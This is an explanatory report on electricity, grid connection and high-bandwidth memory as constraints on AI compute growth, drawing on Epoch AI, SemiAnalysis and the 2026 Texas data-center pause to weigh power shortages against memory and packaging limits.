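# Electricity and high-bandwidth memory as limits on AI compute growth, and the record of past forecasts

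## How electricity and memory enter the supply of AI compute

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies use to build and run artificial-intelligence systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel. Tens of thousands of these chips work together in a data center, a building or campus that supplies them with electricity, cooling and network links. The world's stock of AI compute therefore depends on how many chips factories can make and how many of those chips data centers can power. People who debate what limits the growth of AI compute most often name two inputs, electricity delivered to the data center and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor.

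Researchers measure computing work in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024) that would supply the same capacity. Customers had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates such totals from company filings, permits and satellite images.

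### Training, inference and the need for fast memory

A language model predicts what comes next in a text by combining the text with a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights by running the model on an enormous body of text, comparing its predictions with the actual continuations, and adjusting the weights slightly each time. During inference, the finished model answers a prompt by producing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

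Memory speed matters so much because models produce tokens one at a time. A model has too many weights to fit inside the processor, so they are stored in HBM, and the processor has to read them again for every token, although some models use only a fraction of their weights for each one. The processor must also read the stored context, a record of intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation.

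In a hypothetical example, a model with 100 billion one-byte weights runs on a chip that can read 5 terabytes a second from memory and do 10^15 operations a second. For each token, reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at about two operations per weight, takes 0.2 milliseconds. The processor is therefore idle about 99% of the time, and the user gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

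Operators recover much of that idle time by serving many users together, because the chip can read the weights once for the whole batch. With 50 users, the arithmetic takes 10 milliseconds and reading the weights still takes 20. But each user has a separate context, which the chip must also read at each step. If each context takes up 2 gigabytes, the chip has another 100 gigabytes to read, which lengthens the step to 40 milliseconds and halves each user's speed to 25 tokens a second. The memory must also hold 200 gigabytes instead of 100. Inference therefore needs memory that is both fast and large, and longer conversations increase the speed and capacity required.

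Training is less limited by memory speed. The text already exists, so the processor can work on thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, and the arithmetic usually takes longer than the reading. Training still needs a lot of memory to hold the weights, the intermediate results and the running statistics kept for each weight. According to figures used in a 2024 Epoch AI study of the limits to AI scaling, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model released that year, with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. At their rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second each, those chips could have done about 10^26 FLOP in that time, so they achieved about 40% of their rated output. They fell short partly because they had to wait for data from memory and from other chips.

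Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. The model generates these attempts token by token, as it does in inference, so this stage of training relies on memory in the same way.

### From silicon wafer to working data center

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the four largest designers of AI chips, and all of them outsource the manufacturing. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, and prints dozens at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, and that a logic die leaves the factory roughly 16 weeks before the finished AI chip ships.

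A product takes sixteen weeks to get from an existing factory to the customer. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said a new factory (a "fab") takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. He was answering a question about Terafab, a chip-making venture that Elon Musk had announced, so he had a reason to stress how slowly a newcomer could catch up. Some of TSMC's own schedules are faster. In October 2026 the company announced another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, for its 3-nanometer process, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, as reported by 张 in *台积电法说会*. That is less than two years from announcement to volume production, though work may have begun earlier, and a fab starting volume production is still well short of full output.

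Three companies make HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They make dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and stack them, so expanding supply requires new capacity for both steps. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix’s $655 million chip test bed* reports that SK hynix's first fab at Yongin, which will make dies, was about 89% complete in November 2026, and that the company had moved the opening of its first clean room up by three months to February 2027. Another SK hynix plant, costing $13 billion, will not start until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

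Samsung broke ground on a new plant for the stacking in November 2026. The Russian-language report *Samsung вложит $34 млрд в производство памяти HBM* (2026) gives June 2028 as the line's start date, about a year earlier than Samsung first planned, and says volume production may not begin until May 2029. The May 2029 date comes from Korean press reports, and Samsung has not confirmed it. Opening dates are the easiest part of a schedule to advertise, and all these schedules come from companies that have customers and shareholders to reassure.

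The next step is to join the logic die and the HBM stacks into one unit. TSMC does most of this too, using a process called CoWoS, one of several kinds of advanced packaging. This happens about eight weeks before shipment, so the HBM must be on hand by then. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but the outside estimates that Epoch uses rise more than fourfold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. If these estimates are roughly right, packaging lines can grow much faster than fabs. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* reports that TSMC's finance chief told investors in October 2026 that the company would ensure enough CoWoS capacity for its customers, though this is only a supplier's promise.

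Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the packaged chips into servers and racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet just over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips.

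Construction times for the building vary widely. For the large sites that Epoch tracks, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the largest at under two years from empty land to operation. Musk's company xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in a disused factory in 122 days, after hearing that the job would take two years. Some of the spread comes from using different endpoints, since a campus can switch on its first hall long before its last. To date a site's first operation, Epoch AI assumes that a hall starts working 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. It assumes a later date if the cooling or power equipment is missing.

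The last input is the power connection. A utility can supply power through the public grid, after a study and approval by the grid operator, or the developer can generate it on site, usually from natural gas. Many developers do both. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas plant and add a grid connection as it grew. Epoch's 2024 study estimated that a large new supply of gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to expand. A data center can be built in under two years, so a developer who started both at once would finish the building more than a year before the new power was ready.

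### What makes a constraint binding

Every chip needs all of these inputs, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. A simple formula captures this. Let P, M and W be the power, memory and packaging available, and p, m and w the amounts that one chip needs. The number of chips that can run is then

N = min(P/p, M/m, W/w)

where "min" means the smallest of the three. Each fraction is the number of chips that one input could support if the other two were plentiful. A binding constraint is an input whose small increase would raise total output, while more of any other input would not.

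As an invented example, suppose a company has 20 megawatts of power, 64,000 HBM stacks and 600 packaging wafers. Each chip needs 2 kilowatts and 8 stacks, and each wafer yields 15 chips. The power would support 10,000 chips, the memory 8,000 and the packaging 9,000. The company can therefore deploy N = 8,000 chips, which leaves 4 megawatts unused. Because memory is the limit, buying more power would not increase that number.

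Suppose the company now obtains 25% more memory, for a total of 80,000 stacks, enough for 10,000 chips. N rises by only 12.5%, to 9,000, because packaging becomes the limit. If the company then raises packaging to 720 wafers, enough for 10,800 chips, N rises to 10,000, where power and memory both limit it. Neither binds by the strict definition, because the company must add both to raise N further. A supply chain that has grown for some years under good planning will tend to reach ties like this, which is one reason well-informed people can name different bottlenecks in the same month.

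The word "bottleneck" also covers several situations that the formula keeps apart. A high cost is one. If a developer can have all the electricity it wants at double the usual price, electricity is dear but N does not fall. Epoch's 2024 study expected the infrastructure for powering GPUs to cost around 40% as much as the GPUs themselves by 2030, which is a heavy bill and no limit on the number of chips for anyone able to pay it. (For a company with a fixed budget B and a full cost of b per chip, money is simply one more input, and B/b goes into the formula with the rest.)

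A shortage may only delay growth. If memory is short in 2027 but ample by 2029, it is a binding constraint only until supply catches up, and the loss is the output forgone in the meantime. A claim that something is the binding constraint should therefore specify when. For electricity it should also specify where, because memory stacks can be shipped anywhere by air, while spare grid capacity in one region may be useless in another.

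Electricity and HBM have no ceiling anywhere near present use that money and time could not raise, because people know how to build more power plants and memory factories. The argument is about how fast supply can grow and at what price. The closest thing to an absolute ceiling in Epoch's study is the "latency wall". Training steps must run in sequence and each takes some minimum time, so a training run on hardware like that of 2024 could not exceed about 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. Even the lower figure is 75,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and different networks or training methods could change the limit.

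The formula has no term for logic dies, a simplification that matters later. One reason to leave them out is that, by Epoch's estimates for 2025, the four big designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Epoch concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year. The 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because HBM and CoWoS have few other buyers and AI chips would take most of the supply even in a glut. The 12% is stronger evidence, because it means that AI companies could still get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. But that slack can run out. On TSMC's April 2026 call, a JPMorgan analyst told Wei that customers were describing wafers as the biggest constraint, and Wei said he expected supply to stay very tight into 2027. Logic therefore deserves a fourth term, L/l, though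 it is not independent of the others, because TSMC's 3-nanometer lines also make base dies for HBM.

The needs per chip also change. TSMC plans a CoWoS package for 2028 that can hold up to 20 HBM stacks, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, has eight. A package of that size would do far more work than a B200, so compute need not fall if fewer chips are made.

A memory stack stays in the chip it is built into, so each year's new chips need newly made memory. Connected power can be reused, because when a site's owner scraps old chips, the power they drew becomes available for new ones. To compare the two over a single year, P must be the power that is freed or comes online that year, and M the memory made that year.

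### What a gigawatt figure measures

People discussing AI's use of electricity often confuse power with energy. Power is a rate, measured in watts, kilowatts, megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Energy is power added up over time, so one gigawatt drawn for a full year is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Epoch's 2024 study cites a Goldman Sachs projection of 400 TWh for data centers in 2030, an average draw of about 46 GW.

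The distinction matters because a grid must meet peak demand, whatever the yearly total. A single query uses very little energy. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* reports company figures of 0.24 watt-hours for a median text prompt to Google's Gemini and about 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query, though both companies have an incentive to report low numbers. The yearly total is also modest. In July 2026 Epoch AI put AI at a few percent of annual US electricity consumption. A developer can't use either the per-query or the yearly figures to determine whether a given site can get a gigawatt in 2028.

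A data center also draws more power than its GPUs alone. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much more for a site at full load, using the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. A server needs 1.53 times the power of its GPUs because of the other processors and links inside it. The switches and management computers between servers multiply that by 1.14, which gives the IT power, the total for all computing equipment. Cooling, lighting and distribution losses multiply the IT power by about 1.4, which gives the facility power. This last factor, facility power divided by IT power, is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Operators usually state it as a yearly average, while Epoch's 1.4 is for peak load. The three factors multiply to 2.44, so the GPUs account for only about 40% of the facility power.

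The peak power demand of the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 can be estimated from Epoch's 2024 figures, treated here as historical data. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch put its peak demand at 1,700 watts after including its share of other equipment, cooling and losses. For 16,000 H100s, that comes to about 27 MW.

Quite different figures for the same cluster can also be correct, depending on what is counted. Counting the GPUs alone gives 11 MW. Dividing the 27 MW by a PUE of 1.2, the study's figure for AI data centers, gives an IT power of about 23 MW. Epoch AI estimates that, because of idle time and maintenance, large AI sites draw 60–80% of their capacity on average. That would put this cluster's average at 16 to 22 MW. Running at the full 27 MW for 72 days would use 47 gigawatt-hours.

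National and world totals have the same ambiguities on a scale a thousand times larger. Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW for AI worldwide at the end of 2025 is the rated power of the AI chips sold up to then, multiplied by 2.5 for overheads. It represents the power those chips would need if they all ran at once, not measured consumption, and it includes any chips still in warehouses. Announcements also include planned capacity that is not yet operating. An April 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects more than 9 GW for OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States by 2029, of which 0.3 GW was operating when the summary was written.

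A gigawatt supports more computing each year. According to Epoch, the IT power of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while its computing capacity has doubled every seven. Power therefore grew 2.3 times a year and compute 3.3 times, so each watt yielded about 40% more computing than a year earlier. Epoch separately estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves at the same yearly rate. In the formula, p per H100-equivalent keeps falling, and a forecast that holds it fixed will overstate the electricity that a given amount of AI compute requires.

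## The case that electricity and grid connection are the limit

Even with more efficient chips, AI companies need more power every year. People who regard electricity as the limit argue that grids, especially in America, cannot deliver that power as fast as the chips arrive. Several heads of large companies have said so publicly. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". It also quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying that his company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Both have something to gain from this view. Huang's newest chips do more work per watt than older ones, so a customer short of power has a reason to buy them, and Zuckerberg's company would benefit from faster permits.

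The most direct evidence came from Microsoft. On a podcast in late 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was no longer the supply of chips but a shortage of "warm shells", meaning buildings that already have power and cooling. Without enough of them, he risked having chips in inventory that he could not plug in. For Microsoft at that moment, more memory would not have put more chips to work. The remark doesn't show much beyond that, because Nadella did not say how many chips were idle, and slow construction can delay a shell as well as a slow utility.

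It also doesn't show what limits the world's total, because each company can be short of a different input. Suppose one company has 12,000 chips and power for 10,000, while another has 10,000 chips and power for 12,000. Together they have 22,000 chips and enough power to run them all, but they run only 20,000 because the first lacks power and the second lacks chips, unless they can rent capacity to each other.

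IFP, a technology policy think tank, made a more careful case in 2024. It accepted that memory and packaging were limiting the supply of AI chips in the near term, but said that those limits affected data centers everywhere, whereas power was a problem particular to the United States. IFP thought AI data centers worldwide could need over 130 GW more power by 2030, while forecasters expected American generation to grow by only 30 GW, much of it unsuitable for a load that runs day and night. By this argument, an American power shortage might push data centers to Brazil or the Gulf states, where American firms were already looking, without reducing the number of chips in use worldwide.

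### How much power US AI would need

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in *Build AI in America* (2025) that AI in the United States would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. It based this on other organizations' forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, had projected that US AI computing equipment would draw 56 GW by then, not counting cooling. RAND, a research institute, had projected 117 GW for AI worldwide, and the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had projected 74 to 132 GW for all US data centers, including those not used for AI. Because these forecasts measure different things, they could support little more than a round lower bound.

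Anthropic expected a single frontier training run to need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of American companies competing at that level, training alone would take 20 to 25 GW. Many forecasters expect inference to use at least as much, which would bring the total to 40 to 50 GW or more.

Epoch AI put the power capacity of AI worldwide at 30 GW at the end of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, US capacity would have to more than triple in three years to reach 50 GW by the end of 2028. Anthropic argued that a site meant to run in 2028 would need its permits by 2026, because construction could take up to two years, and that many of the approvals took at least two years on average.

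The estimate has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic buys a great deal of computing capacity, and it published the number in a report that asked the government to speed up permits. Second, and more important here, RAND extrapolated from trends in chip production, so it assumed that the chips and the memory inside them will exist. This method can show that power will fall short if chips arrive on trend, but not that power will run out before memory does.

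### Power plants and the equipment they need

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed current version of the argument in *US Grid Constraints*. They work at SemiAnalysis and sell the forecasts that the argument rests on. They expect US data centers to add 21 GW in 2026, with additions rising to 84 GW by 2030. They expect American grids to gain only about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising to over 20 GW by the end of the decade, and factories and homes need part of that.

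Firm capacity is the part of a plant's output that planners can rely on when the grid is most at risk. For solar panels, it is much smaller than rated output. Panels all produce at the same hours, so each new one helps less once the main risk of a shortage is after sunset. Batteries have a similar problem. Once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover a four-hour shortage, the remaining risk is a longer shortage, which another four-hour battery barely reduces. The country is adding over 20 GW each of solar and batteries a year, but most of that does not count as firm.

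Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect fewer than 10 GW of gas plants to be completed a year in 2026 and 2027, because satellite images and construction records show too few plants far enough along. Bean (2026), in *Growing the U.S. Electricity System*, a University of Houston white paper, reports that turbine prices should reach $600 per kilowatt by 2027, three times the 2019 level. At that price, turbines would cost $600 million per gigawatt, while Works in Progress puts the cost of OpenAI's 1.2 GW Abilene campus at well over $40 billion. A developer spending that much can afford the turbines, but will have more trouble getting them delivered soon enough.

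| What a project needs | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New gas turbine | 3–4 years, against a norm of about 18 months | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, June 2026 |
| New gas turbine | About 5 years on average in 2025 | Bean, August 2026 |
| Transformer linking a power plant to the grid | 3–4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Transformers and circuit breakers from US makers | Up to about 3 years | Anthropic, July 2025 |
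| Combined-cycle gas plant, from planning to operation | 4–6 years in some regions | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Approval to connect a power plant | 4–6 years | Anthropic, July 2025 |
| New transmission line | Over 10 years on average since 2005 | Anthropic, July 2025 |

These times overlap, because a developer can order a turbine while the grid operator is still studying the connection. But ordering early means paying for equipment that the developer may have no place to use. The two turbine figures probably differ because they were counted differently, so the gap between them is not evidence that the shortage is easing. There is some other evidence of easing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report a surge of turbines on the resale market and had already warned that orders might be near a temporary peak.

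Equipment delays also affect data centers that only want to buy power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029. The utility cannot get the transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. (Breakers are part of the switchgear, the equipment that disconnects a circuit when something fails.) The developer may have put up large financial guarantees by then, while the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

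The clearest official sign of a generation shortage comes from PJM, which runs the largest US grid, stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to commit to being available in a future year. Works in Progress reports that the cost of the auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that plants offered 134.5 GW of firm capacity in the auction for 2027/28. That left a reserve margin, the surplus over expected peak demand, of 14.4%, about 6.5 GW short of the 20% target.

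The problem extends beyond PJM. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, divides the continent into 23 areas. According to the same SemiAnalysis account, NERC's 2025 long-term assessment found that 13 of them could run short of generating capacity within ten years.

The PJM and NERC findings are about reliability. A grid that misses its reserve target has a higher risk of outages in an extreme week, but it can still connect a new customer if its operator accepts that risk. Both findings also depend on demand forecasts that include data centers not yet built. The figures show that spare capacity is running out, which makes refusals and delays more likely, but they don't measure how many data centers have had to wait.

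### Transmission

Power also has to reach the site. When the lines between cheap power plants and their customers are full, operators have to run more expensive plants closer to those customers, a problem known as congestion. Works in Progress puts the added cost of this and other inefficiencies in the US grid at $11.5 billion in 2023, up 45% in a year.

A new transmission line takes so long mainly because it crosses many jurisdictions. Federal, state and local bodies may each have to approve it, and any of them can delay it. In Texas, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick joined landowners in July 2026 in asking regulators to reject three very high-voltage lines, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. The lines are part of a plan to strengthen supply in the west of the state, one of the areas where Bean expects demand to grow fastest.

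Utilities can add capacity faster and more cheaply by replacing the wires on existing routes than by building new lines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the major expansion in new long-distance lines to come in the 2030s, too late for the data centers that companies are planning for 2028.

### How a connection request moves through the queue

A developer who wants to connect a power plant or a data center sends a request to the grid operator, which puts it in a queue. The next steps are similar on every large US grid.

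1. The operator adds the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and looks for lines or transformers that would overload.
2. It estimates the cost of the upgrades that would prevent this, and the developer decides whether to go on. Almost 40% of the developers who withdrew between 2020 and 2023 did so at this point.
3. If the developer stays, the operator works out how to attach the project physically and quotes a price for that as well.
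4. The two sign a connection agreement, and only then does the utility begin building the upgrades.

Works in Progress reports that the median wait for power plants to connect to the grid rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. It also reports that developers who signed connection agreements in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months since their request. If the 55 months run until the plant starts operating, well over a year of the wait comes after the agreement is signed, while crews build the plant and the grid upgrades. Data centers wait in a separate queue, so these delays affect them only indirectly, through the supply of new power.

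Grid operators have traditionally studied connection requests in the order they arrive, at almost no charge. This can cause problems when a developer withdraws. Suppose a substation can carry 300 MW more at peak, and developers A, B and C request 300 MW each, in that order. The operator reserves the existing capacity for A, tells B to pay for a $60 million upgrade, and studies C's request on the assumption that B's upgrade will be built. Then A, which never had a customer, withdraws. B can take the existing capacity, so the upgrade is no longer needed and won't be built. The operator must then redo C's study, which assumed that it would be.

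Restudies like this can continue after a project is finished. Works in Progress cites a 242 MW wind farm whose upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had started running.

Developers have good reasons to request grid connections early and to file more requests than they have projects. A request costs little, and an early place in the queue may be worth a great deal. Some developers file before they have a customer. Others plan one project but file for it in several places to see which utility makes the best offer, and each request needs its own study. As the queue gets longer, developers gain more from filing early and often, so more requests come in. Developers have withdrawn 72% of all the requests they have submitted since 2000.

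Many grid operators now charge higher deposits, ask for proof that the developer has land, and study projects in groups so that one withdrawal affects fewer results. In June 2026 federal regulators approved a fast track that should let PJM study selected power plants in about ten months.

The queue is no longer the main obstacle to new generation in PJM, and faster studies won't help with projects that fail later. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, power plants totaling about 57 GW in PJM have finished their studies and have agreements signed or on offer. But since 2020 developers have abandoned 24 GW of plants after signing, including 13.5 GW of gas, largely because they could not get permits, equipment or financing.

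### Why a queue is not a forecast

The queue of large power users in Texas shows that requests to connect can far exceed real demand. In October 2025, ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, had connection requests from data centers totaling 143.5 GW. By August 2026, requests from all large users exceeded 474 GW, about 90% of it from data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Data center requests had roughly tripled in ten months. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that the grid's record demand is 91 GW, set on July 22, 2026.

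Estimates of what developers will build are far lower than what they have requested. Bean reports that in April 2026, when the queue stood at 465 GW, ERCOT weighted the projects by their probability and arrived at 113 GW, about a quarter of the total. ERCOT thought about 60 GW was likely to be complete within five years, which was more than other forecasters expected, and only about 11 GW was under construction.

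In September ERCOT sorted the requests in preparation for Batch Zero, its first group study of large users. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT provisionally placed 204 projects totaling 66.4 GW in the top tier, for loads that it had already studied enough. Those projects alone would equal almost three-quarters of the grid's record demand. Another 158 projects, totaling 127.9 GW, were to enter the group study. ERCOT left out the remaining 373 projects, totaling 302.2 GW, but they can wait for a later study. Projects in the top tier average about 325 MW, and those in the other two groups about 810 MW, so the less advanced plans tend to be bigger.

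Texas has also made it more expensive to stay in line. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that most large users had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24 to enter Batch Zero. For a 500 MW project, that comes to $25 million, which is a small part of the construction budget but a lot to risk just to hold a place.

### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before approving any more. ERCOT suspended Batch Zero the same day. It also stopped allowing data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power.

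About 300 large data centers face delay under the pause, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), fewer than the 1,800 frozen projects reported in headlines. The order does not apply in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, and it may not apply to sites that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Projects between 25 and 75 MW have to answer the audit's questions, but they were never part of Batch Zero.

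Even fewer projects were about to start drawing power. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a note by a law firm that advises developers, lists six large users due for ERCOT's August stability assessment and seventeen that might qualify for the November one. Sites undergo this assessment before they can draw power. These are the projects the pause could delay in 2026. For the rest, the key date is April 9, 2027, when ERCOT is due to publish the Batch Zero results. As of August, ERCOT had not asked to move that deadline, but it said it might.

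Abbott widened the freeze on September 21 by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audit was complete, as Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports. This could also affect developers who had avoided the August order by planning their own gas plants, because such plants need air permits from that agency. The agency was issuing permits again by November 16, about eight weeks later.

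The grid pause has continued, with no public sign as of November 28 that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's findings are due on December 10, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects have answered the questionnaire, but only six of more than 400 had agreed by December 3 to let ERCOT publish their answers. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa may go further than Abbott did, since she has promised a moratorium on data centers once she takes office.

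The Texas pause is good evidence that permission to connect can suddenly become the limit for a whole region, and weaker evidence of an electricity shortage. Abbott did cite grid stability, but his stated reason for the audit was that companies had ignored a state survey about their power and water use. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that only 28 of 377 had replied.

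### Local opposition

New York went further than Texas in July 2026, when it became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes the moratorium as lasting a year. New York is a smaller market than Virginia or Texas, so the direct loss of computing capacity is probably modest, and the moratorium matters more as a precedent for states with larger markets.

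Polls suggest that others could follow. In a June survey by Reuters and Ipsos, only a third of Americans approved of the pace of data center construction. Bean cites another poll in which at least seven in ten said they would oppose a data center near their home. But people who oppose a project don't always stop it, and neither poll measures how many megawatts opponents have blocked.

Local resistance can also reduce the power supply by blocking energy projects rather than data centers. Anthropic's report lists state and local zoning among the most common reasons that energy projects fail. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite figures that attribute 29% of the schedule changes at planned power plants in PJM between January 2023 and January 2026 to permitting, and 23% to supply-chain delays. Bean still ranks long-term power contracts and permission to connect to the grid as the main limits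 on large data centers, but sees local opposition growing.

### A shortage of connections or of energy?

Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but lacks a quick way to connect them to it. Every American grid has more generating capacity waiting to connect than its customers use at peak. Much of the existing system stands idle most of the time, because utilities size it for a few extreme hours a year. In Texas in 2024, 42% of capacity went unused half the time. Works in Progress proposes letting developers bid for faster grid-connection studies, and letting new power plants connect before the upgrades are finished if they agree to shut down when the lines are full.

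The distinction makes no immediate difference to a developer who has chips but no power. P in the formula is the power delivered to the site, which is equally low whether the developer is waiting for a turbine or an approval.

The distinction does affect how quickly the limit can ease, but the objection is only partly right about this. Idle capacity at night does not help on the hottest afternoon of the year unless the data center can cut its draw or run on its own supply for those hours. PJM is short of firm capacity at peak demand, and connecting data centers faster would make that shortage worse. Connecting power plants faster would help, and Works in Progress estimates that PJM's expensive auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in its queue had been running. But the developers of the 24 GW that fell through in PJM already had their connection agreements.

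The main obstacle differs by region. Texas's grid operator connects power plants faster than any other in the US because it lets them start before grid upgrades are complete. The immediate obstacle for a large data center in Texas is an audit that regulators could end in a day. In PJM, a developer who gets permission tomorrow may still need a new power plant to be built somewhere on the grid, and a gas turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive in 2029 or 2030.

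## The case that power can be bought, at a price

A developer who can't wait until 2029 for a new turbine can buy someone else's place in the line, order a different kind of generator, or agree to use less power when the grid is short. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 essay by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think and company heads have suggested. It appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, where authors give their own views and not necessarily the institute's.

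Ostrovsky (2026) argues much the same in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Energy costs little next to hardware, so companies that can pay for chips can probably pay for power too. They can buy gas turbines quickly, and solar panels with batteries. They can also use the existing grid better by drawing less at peak hours, and if no single place has enough power, they can link data centers in several places.

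Ostrovsky also notes that real electricity prices stayed roughly flat during the decades when US generation did not grow, which suggests that generation stalled because customers didn't want more power, not because nobody could build more. Recent price increases weaken this evidence. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Decades of flat demand are also a poor guide to how fast supply can respond when demand jumps.

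### What a power plant adds to the bill

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* put the cost of power infrastructure at about 20% of the cost of the GPUs for H100s, and projected that this would rise to 40% by 2030. At the older prices in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, the starting share is similar. A gas plant for a 1 GW site costs $3.5 billion, which is 17.5% of the $20 billion cost of the chips.

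More recent prices allow a new calculation. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) puts the price of an Nvidia GB200 rack at about $3 million. Each rack draws 132 kilowatts, or about 145 with its share of other computing equipment, so a gigawatt of IT power supports about 6,900 racks. Construction averages $11.7 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), also of SemiAnalysis, estimate in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that a power plant for an off-grid site costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

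| Cost per gigawatt | Asterisk's older prices | Prices from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $20 billion | $20.7 billion |
| Building | $10 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Gas plant | $3.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Plant cost relative to chips | 17.5% | 24% |
| Plant's share of all three | 10% | 13% |

The older column covers a gigawatt for the whole site and the newer one covers a gigawatt for the computing equipment alone, so only the percentages are comparable. The percentages have risen, but the plant would have to cost about $8.3 billion to reach Epoch's 40%. Higher turbine prices alone would not raise the cost that far. Even with 2 GW of generators for each gigawatt of IT power, to allow for cooling and spares, turbines at Bean's price of $600 per kilowatt would cost $1.2 billion. Doubling that price would raise the total cost by about 3%.

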